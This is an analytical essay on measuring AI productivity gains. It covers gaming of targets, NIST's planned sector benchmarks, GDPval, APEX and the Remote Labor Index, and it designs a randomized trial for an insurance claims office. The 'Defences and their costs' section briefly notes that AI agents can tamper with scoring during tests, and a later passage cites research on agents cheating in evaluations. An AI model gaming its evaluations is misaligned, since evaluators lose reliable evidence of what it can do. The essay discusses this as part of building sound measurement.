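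After the first year, people may hold back to keep their next target low. Soviet factory directors learned to beat the plan by 5 percent but never by 25, because planners based each new target on the last result.

Government agencies that have bought AI need savings to justify the expense. British estimates of the potential savings from AI run to tens of billions of pounds a year, so an agency will find it awkward to report that it hasn't made its share of them. Its minister may not want to check the figures carefully either. Bevan and Hood suggest that the lack of audits in the health service may have suited a central government that wanted good results. Soviet supervisors, whose own success depended on the same indicators as the factories', often tolerated or even encouraged gaming.

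### Defences and their costs

Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. An agency could publish some items and hide others to measure how much developers have trained towards the public ones. Suppose it writes 400 tasks, publishes 200 chosen at random and hides the rest. If a model later scores 80 percent on the public half and 70 percent on the hidden half, the difference is probably due to publication, since the two halves should be equally hard. The 95 percent confidence interval for that ten-point gap is about 2 to 18 points.

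Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the hidden tasks are realistic or the grading is fair. Bevan and Hood propose publishing the procedure in advance and the details only afterwards. The agency could then publish each year's tasks once it has finished with them, but it would have to keep writing new ones. If replacing a task takes an expert one day, at $1,000 a day, replacing 200 tasks costs $200,000. Hiding the tasks also doesn't stop an AI agent from tampering with the scoring during the test, so someone still has to inspect what it did.

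Random audits work well against claim-splitting. After the staff split 210 claims, 420 of the week's 4,410 files are halves of a split claim, so a random sample of 50 has a better than 99 percent chance of including at least one. But the auditor has to search for other claims from the same incident, because each file looks normal by itself. Audits deter people only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If a manager would earn $10,000 from splitting and faces a one in five chance of an audit that would certainly expose it, the penalty must be above $50,000 to deter them.

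Bevan and Hood also recommend in-person visits. Inspectors of nursing homes in the United States and Australia almost always get a useful tip from staff that would not appear in a spreadsheet. Visits are expensive, but people running a benchmark need only make enough of them to be likely to discover gaming.

Measuring outcomes later makes temporary improvements less useful. The claims office could count a settlement only if nobody has reopened it within a year. But the figure would then arrive a year late, possibly after the office has switched AI models. The American training centres' quick fixes also suggest that a fixed follow-up date is easy to prepare for. Checking each case on a random day between six and eighteen months later would make this harder.

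Several measures together are harder to game than one if a trick that improves one makes another worse. Splitting claims doesn't change the total paid to claimants, so the average payment per settlement falls by 4.8 percent. Rushing decisions leads to more appeals. Reporting settlements, average payments and appeals together gives readers a fair chance of noticing either problem.

Combining many measures into one score loses that advantage. The health service's star ratings did this, and a study of adult critical care found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its treatment. Collecting more measures also takes more staff time, and people can still neglect whatever isn't measured.

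As another remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing jobs by how easily the employer can measure them. Some handlers would only settle claims and earn a bonus for volume, while others would check them for a fixed wage. Nobody could then raise their pay by skipping the checks. But the handlers who settle claims would have less reason to get them right, and passing files between people takes time.

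Whoever measures a productivity gain should not benefit from reporting a large one. Developers should therefore not run benchmarks of AI models, and the vendor, the manager and any consultant paid a share of the savings should not measure the gain in the claims office. Independence is hard to achieve because outsiders need data that only the organisation has, and the organisation may limit what they can publish, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. A contract that guarantees the evaluator access to the data and the right to publish would help, but companies may refuse to sign it.

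An agency could also remove the reward. Campbell observed that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the election results, although elections had far more safeguards against fraud. For decades, hardly anyone's power had depended on the census figures. But people may ignore a figure that has no consequences. Many of England's ambulance services missed their target by a wide margin for years, until the star ratings gave their managers something to lose.

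A compromise is to attach small rewards to figures that are easy to manipulate and larger ones to figures that have passed an audit. In the claims office, the manager could use the weekly count to decide where to try the tool next, while bonuses could depend on the number of households whose claims were still correctly settled a year later.

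## The proposed sector benchmarks put to the test

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released on 23 July 2025, devotes half a sentence to sector benchmarks. It directs NIST to launch efforts in domains such as health care, energy and agriculture. These should help national AI standards to be written and taken up sooner, and should measure the productivity gains from AI "at realistic tasks".

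Those last three words make the requirement easy to meet. A benchmark that timed doctors writing notes would satisfy the plan even if hospitals treated no more patients as a result. NIST can also measure output, but the plan doesn't require it.

### What NIST has done so far

In an update of 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) described work in five sectors. Only one of them, health care, is among the plan's three examples. In manufacturing and cybersecurity, NIST had used its existing industry contacts to identify problems, possible standards and productivity measures, and was designing pilot projects. It didn't name the measures, but its goal is that the pilots "will lead to impactful AI adoption and substantial productivity increases".

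A pilot with that goal is a demonstration rather than a test, so it makes sense to run it where AI is likely to work. But the result is then a poor guide to the whole sector. Suppose a sector has 100 factories of equal size, and AI would raise productivity by 10 percent in the ten best suited to it and by 1 percent in the other 90. Pilots in those ten would show a gain of 10 percent, but the average gain across all 100 would be 1.9 percent.

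NIST and the White House science office arranged online roundtables about barriers to AI adoption in health care, finance and education. They asked for examples of failed adoption as well as successes, which is useful because firms seldom publicise their failures. They planned to produce a road map of AI evaluations that would lower the barriers, rather than an estimate of how much AI helps.

In August, NIST joined the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI, through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). The mission may produce deployments worth measuring, but NIST's participation does not itself provide data on productivity gains.

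The NIST unit responsible for much of this work, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of the recent work NIST lists for it concerns other subjects, such as Chinese models, security and incident response. The think tank IFP, which set out to estimate the cost of the centre's assignments, says the centre should help answer questions such as whether a model would help someone develop biological weapons. Work on sector productivity has to compete with such questions for staff and money.

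The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* finds progress on most of the plan's 103 recommendations. Work on the sector benchmarks has so far consisted of preparing to measure productivity gains.

### The tools NIST is preparing

The tool closest to the productivity assignment is SP 2400-801, a draft on uplift studies that NIST released on 24 November 2026. Comments are open until 22 February 2027. The draft explains how to evaluate uplift, so it won't itself provide a figure for any sector.

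Guidance is needed even on what "uplift" means. RAND researchers have used the word for any improvement in human performance with AI, Britain's AI Security Institute for AI's help to people planning serious harm, and OpenAI for the improvement from one model to the next. Of these definitions, only RAND's clearly covers an ordinary office worker using AI.

The final guidance will be much more useful for measuring productivity if it requires researchers to specify what the control group works with. Suppose a claims handler needs 20 minutes to write a letter from scratch, 12 minutes with a template and 10 minutes with AI. AI cuts the time by 50 percent compared with a blank page, but by only 17 percent compared with the office's existing template. Two perfectly randomized trials could produce these different results. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed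 and Bergman, lists the choice of baseline among the field's open questions and adds that researchers often neglect to evaluate AI after people have started using it.

A second draft, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks, in which a program gives a model a set of tasks and scores the answers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026, the draft is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI. It covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. According to the draft, as reported by ExecutiveGov, such benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable, and less well when the work is subjective, changes over time or involves people.

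Most jobs have all three of those difficulties, so by NIST's own account, automated benchmarks are the wrong tool for much of what the Action Plan calls for measuring. They can still help a hospital or an insurer decide which model to try first.

Even a well-chosen benchmark needs careful statistics. NIST's *New Report* introduces separate guidance, AI 800-3, on using explicit statistical models to analyse results, because the same score can be used to measure performance on the tested tasks or to estimate performance across an occupation. If a model passes 140 of 200 tasks, its score on those tasks is 70 percent. But if the tasks are a sample of an occupation's work, the 95 percent interval for the whole occupation runs from about 64 to 76 percent. If the benchmark's developers chose the 200 tasks because they were easy to grade, that interval is too narrow, because it accounts only for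 random sampling error.

### Hidden data and private data

In July 2026 NIST (2026) published a road map for its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Developers volunteer their models for testing on data that NIST keeps in a closed environment, so they can't train the models on it beforehand. NIST also supplies the metrics and the scoring. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) reports that the first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

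These tests protect against one kind of gaming, but they measure accuracy, not productivity. A model that reads images from an emergency more accurately might help a fire service reach people sooner, but someone would have to observe fire services to find out. Participation is also voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can choose not to take part.

NIST's agreement with the non-profit OpenMined could do more for sector benchmarks, because the best evidence on output is usually in records that firms won't hand over. OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets a researcher write an analysis and the owner of the data run it, so that only the approved result leaves the firm. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) mentions "workforce or productivity uplift" as something this research could help measure. For example, an insurer could let NIST calculate correct settlements per hour without revealing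 any customer's file.

The method protects privacy, but it doesn't guarantee honest data or a complete record. If the insurer can see results before deciding whether to release them, it can approve the good ones and block the rest. The insurer should therefore agree in advance to run a fixed analysis and release the results, whatever they are.

Another draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method by which an organisation designs its own assessment of an AI system's real-world effects. This method suits a manager who wants to know whether a tool works in one office, but it suits a sector benchmark less well, because if 50 hospitals each design a different assessment, nobody can average the results.

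### Benchmarks built from people's jobs

While NIST prepares its methods, companies already publish scores on tasks taken from real occupations. These scores measure capability, but people often cite them in arguments about productivity.

OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks, of which 220 are public. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on work they had produced in their jobs, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts from the same occupation compare the model's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they judge the model's work to be at least as good. The models that Mercor tested in 2026 scored about 80 percent on the public tasks and about 60 percent on Mercor's own, harder set.

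OpenAI also estimated how such a score might translate into time. On the public tasks, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Suppose the expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. With $w$ as the model's success rate and 4.5 minutes for the model's own work, the expected time is

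$$4.5 + 109 + (1 - w) \times 404 \text{ minutes}$$

OpenAI's GPT-5, the company's best model when GDPval appeared in 2025, succeeded about 39 percent of the time. The expected time was therefore 360 minutes, and the expert worked 1.12 times as fast. GPT-5 alone had been about 90 times as fast as the expert. The same formula shows what higher scores would be worth:

| Model's success rate | Expert's speed compared with working by hand |
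|---|---|
| 39% | 1.12 times |
| 60% | 1.5 times |
| 80% | 2.1 times |
| 100% | 3.6 times |

The last row shows the maximum gain as long as people spend 109 minutes on review. The estimate could be too low because an expert can often repair a flawed draft instead of starting again, or too high because reviewers miss mistakes. It also covers only one task, so if tasks of this kind fill 30 percent of a job, a success rate of 80 percent could raise output per hour by at most about 18 percent.

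Mercor's AI Productivity Index (APEX) uses experts' checklists instead of comparisons, and a language model does the grading. The first version had 200 tasks in investment banking, law, consulting and primary care. The newer version, for agents, leaves out medicine. The best model on that version passes about two thirds of the corporate law items.

Checklists make grading quick and consistent, but which items a model misses matters as much as how many. An agent that gets nine of ten points right in a contract review but overlooks an unlimited liability clause scores 90 percent, and the mistake may cost the client a lot of money. A lawyer also has to check all ten points if they can't tell which one the agent missed.

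The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, comes closest to testing what customers buy. It consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and product design, which took the original freelancers a median of 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare an agent's finished files with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. In the first results, the best agent succeeded on only 2.5 percent of projects. Agents have improved greatly since then, so that figure is now useful mainly as a baseline.

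An agent can score low on this index and still make workers much more productive. Suppose a project takes a freelancer 20 hours by hand. An agent's version isn't good enough to sell, but the freelancer can finish it in 12 hours. The agent scores zero on that project, while the freelancer's output per hour rises by 67 percent. A high score could overstate the gain if clients had to spend hours finding out which projects had failed.

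### Five questions for each proposal

The table puts the proposals to the five questions from the claims office. For uplift studies and automated benchmarks, it describes the usual practice.

| Proposal | Is it output? | Compared with what? | At what quality? | After which costs? | Who gains if it is high? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's sector pilots | No measure named by March 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | The firms taking part, and NIST as a promoter of adoption |
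| Uplift studies (SP 2400-801) | Usually one task, but it can be | People without AI, or with an older model | Good if experts grade the work | Working time, seldom fees or training | The vendor, and often the funder |
| Automated benchmarks (AI 800-2) | No | Other models | Whatever a program can check | Sometimes computing costs | Developers |
| AITE | No | Other models, on hidden data | Accuracy of image analysis | None | Developers |
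| GDPval | Finished documents | An expert's version | Blind judgement by experts | Review time, in a separate estimate | OpenAI |
| APEX | Finished documents | A checklist | Share of items passed | None | The developer with the top score |
| Remote Labor Index | Finished projects | A freelancer's version | Whether a client would accept it | Price of the freelancer and the agent | Developers |

Only uplift studies compare people with AI to similar people without it, so only they can establish a productivity gain. Whether they measure output depends on their design. A trial that gives AI to half of a hospital's doctors and times their notes measures a task, while one that gives AI to half of a region's hospitals and counts treated patients measures output. SP 2400-801 could become the basis of a good sector benchmark if its final version recommends reporting AI's effect on finished work as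 well as on the task.

The Remote Labor Index measures output in complete products with known market prices, which most uplift studies can't do. But no person works with the agent, so the index measures how much work AI could take over, not how much more productive it makes people. Researchers could fix this by giving the same projects to freelancers, letting half of them use an agent, and recording the hours each project takes.

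The last column also needs careful reading, because a commercial interest doesn't always push a figure upwards. Knowing which way it pushes is more useful than knowing that it exists. OpenAI published GDPval results in which a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, did better than its own, which counts in OpenAI's favour. Mercor and Scale AI sell data that developers use to improve models, so a low score may help their business as much as a high one.

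AITE has the best protection against training on the test but the narrowest tasks. GDPval has much more realistic tasks, but 220 of them are public. NIST could combine these strengths by asking professionals in each sector to write tasks and keeping them hidden. That would make a better capability test, but measuring productivity would still require an uplift study.

### Should NIST measure what it promotes?

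In a March update, NIST put the "diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy" first among CAISI's areas of focus. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is now the industry's main point of contact in the US government. Its listed duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, but not measuring productivity.

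An agency in that position would find a disappointing result awkward. It could avoid or play down such a result without falsifying anything, by choosing a promising sector, waiting for a newer model or describing a failed pilot as a lesson in implementation. The centre also depends on voluntary agreements with AI companies, which can withdraw their cooperation if they dislike what it publishes.

There is still a good case for NIST. It specialises in measurement, doesn't sell AI, and has a record of publishing results that companies didn't welcome. In 2019 its tests of face recognition software found that many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. CAISI has also published research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations. NIST's close ties to industry give it access to models and private data that an outsider might never get, and more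 than 290 organisations already cooperate with it through a consortium.

In a January report, NIST (2026) discusses how to evaluate whether AI standards achieve their goals and gives worked examples. An agency willing to have its standards evaluated could also let its productivity figures be evaluated.

Statistical agencies could measure the gains instead. Brookings proposes adding data on AI investment and use to the national accounts. The Bureau of Economic Analysis and BLS have no duty to promote AI, and they publish on dates announced in advance. But industry statistics have no control group, and the agencies' independence also has limits. President Trump dismissed the head of BLS in August 2025, on the day of a weak jobs report.

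Dividing the job would be better than giving it to one agency. NIST could write the methods and run the tests, because it knows the most about evaluating AI. The Census Bureau, which already surveys businesses about AI, could draw a random sample of firms so that nobody picks the promising ones. BLS could publish the results on a fixed date. NIST would then be unable to choose who takes part or hold back a bad result, the decisions where a promoter's interest would do the most harm.

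### One deployment, seven figures

The claims office shows how much room there is for choosing a result. All the events below could take place in one deployment.

At first, only 40 volunteers get the AI tool, and they were already faster than the other staff. Then everyone gets it, and drafting, which was 30 percent of the work, takes half as long. But approvals limit the office to 4,200 settlements a week, and the error rate rises from 5 to 8 percent. Meanwhile, staff spend 200 hours a week building a new system around the tool. Finally, head office offers a bonus for volume, and handlers start splitting one claim in twenty into two files after approval.

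| Reported gain | Calculation | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Twice as many drafts per hour of drafting | The speed of one task |
| 45% | 1.26 claims an hour for volunteers, 0.87 for the rest | Mostly a difference that existed before the tool |
| 17.6% | 1 ÷ 0.85 | What the office could reach if approvals kept up |
| 10% | 4,410 files instead of 4,000 | Settlements, with 210 of them counted twice |
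| 7.0% | Correct settlements plus the value of the new system | Output and investment, if the system lasts |
| 5.0% | 4,200 settlements instead of 4,000 | Settlements, right or wrong |
| 1.7% | 3,864 correct settlements instead of 3,800 | Correct settlements |

Two of these figures are wrong as estimates of AI's effect, the 45 percent because of selection and the 10 percent because of gaming. The other five are correct, but each measures something different. A vendor could advertise 100 percent and an auditor could report 1.7 percent without either making an arithmetic error.

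Even the 1.7 percent gain could misstate the effect of AI, because it comes from comparing the office with its own past. If claims became simpler during the year and staff would have settled 3 percent more of them correctly anyway, the office would have reached 3,914 without the tool. AI would then have caused a loss of 1.3 percent.

None of the seven figures includes the price of the tool either. Suppose an hour of staff time costs $50. Before the tool, a correct settlement cost $200,000 ÷ 3,800, or $52.63. If AI fees are $2,000 a week, a correct settlement now costs $202,000 ÷ 3,864, or $52.28, a saving of 0.7 percent. The saving disappears when fees reach about $3,370 a week, or $146 per person per month. In April 2026, the software company was paying $856 per developer per month for Claude Code. At that price, a correct settlement would cost 8 percent more than it did before the tool.

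### A better benchmark for the claims office

A good benchmark for this office should count incidents, such as a burst pipe, for which the insurer has paid the right amount, because a claimant would recognise that as a result. Counting incidents instead of files means the office gains nothing by splitting claims. Each type of incident gets a fixed weight equal to the average hours it took in the year before the tool arrived, and staff record the type when the claimant first calls. Otherwise the office could improve its figure by attracting easy claims or relabelling simple ones as difficult.

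The measure is then weighted correct settlements per hour worked. Hours should include overtime, contractors, training, checking and any time technical staff spend on the tool. The office should also ask a sample of claimants how long they spent on their claim, and report the results separately, so that it doesn't count work moved to claimants as a saving.

Randomizing staff within one office would give a misleading result because the staff share approvers. Splitting the office into ten teams, each with its own approvers, would avoid that problem, but ten teams are too few to reliably detect a gain as small as the one the auditor found. If the yearly change in a team's output has a standard deviation of 8 percent, the standard error of the comparison is about 5 percentage points, three times that gain.

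The test therefore needs more than one office. Suppose the insurer has 60 branches of similar size and draws lots to decide which 30 get the tool for the first 15 months. The other 30 keep the software they already had. Some staff there may use a chatbot anyway, so the insurer should ask about this in an anonymous survey and report the results. It should also record every change of model. If branches later refuse to work without AI, the insurer can give the control group an older model, as METR did in its pilot, and measure the difference between the older and newer models.

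For the quality audit, outside claims experts draw 200 settled incidents at random from each of the 60 branches. Without knowing which branches have the tool, they decide whether the insurer paid the right amount and look for other files from the same incident. At half an hour each, the 12,000 audits take 6,000 hours, about 0.05 percent of the hours the branches' staff work in a year. Before the trial, a panel of claimants and lawyers decides how much a wrong settlement should count against a correct one.

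If branches' yearly changes in output have a standard deviation of 3 percent, this design would measure the gain to within about 1.8 percentage points, including the uncertainty from the audits. It would easily detect a gain of 5 percent. With a true gain of 1.7 percent, the interval would run from about −0.1 to 3.5 percent, so the insurer might need a second year of data to be confident that the tool helped at all. A single office that reports a gain of 1.7 percent after a few weeks can't know whether the gain is real.

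The full costs include AI fees, computing, security, legal advice and the hours spent setting up the tool. If the vendor gives the insurer a discount for taking part, the report should also show the result at the normal price. Hours spent building lasting systems appear on a separate line. The insurer may publish one result that counts these hours as investment, but only next to the result that doesn't. It also has to say how many hours a week the system must save to make up for the hours spent building it.

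How long the measurement takes matters as much as what it costs. The insurer reports the first three months separately, as a learning period. The main measurement covers the next 12 months, so that it includes both the winter storms and the quiet season. Auditors then wait another year for errors to surface in both groups of branches. The final figure therefore arrives 27 months after the start, when the model tested may be long out of date. An interim figure at 15 months, with provisional error rates for both groups, would be more useful for deciding whether to keep the tool. Comparing it with the final figure would show how far to trust the next interim figure.

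The publication rule costs the least of any part of the test, but it may be the hardest to get anyone to agree to. Before drawing lots, the insurer publishes the weights, the analysis plan and the dates on which results will appear. An evaluator whom neither the vendor nor the insurer's managers can dismiss does the calculations, perhaps using OpenMined's software to keep the files private. The results, good or bad, come out on those dates. They include the quality-adjusted and unadjusted gains, an interval around each, and the cost per correct settlement.

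Turning this into a benchmark for the insurance sector requires a random sample of insurers, including some that are unenthusiastic about AI. The report should state how many insurers refused to take part, since a sample of enthusiasts would bring back the selection problem at a larger scale. The benchmark should also include the hours and settlements of rival insurers, because the branches with the tool may have taken some of their customers.
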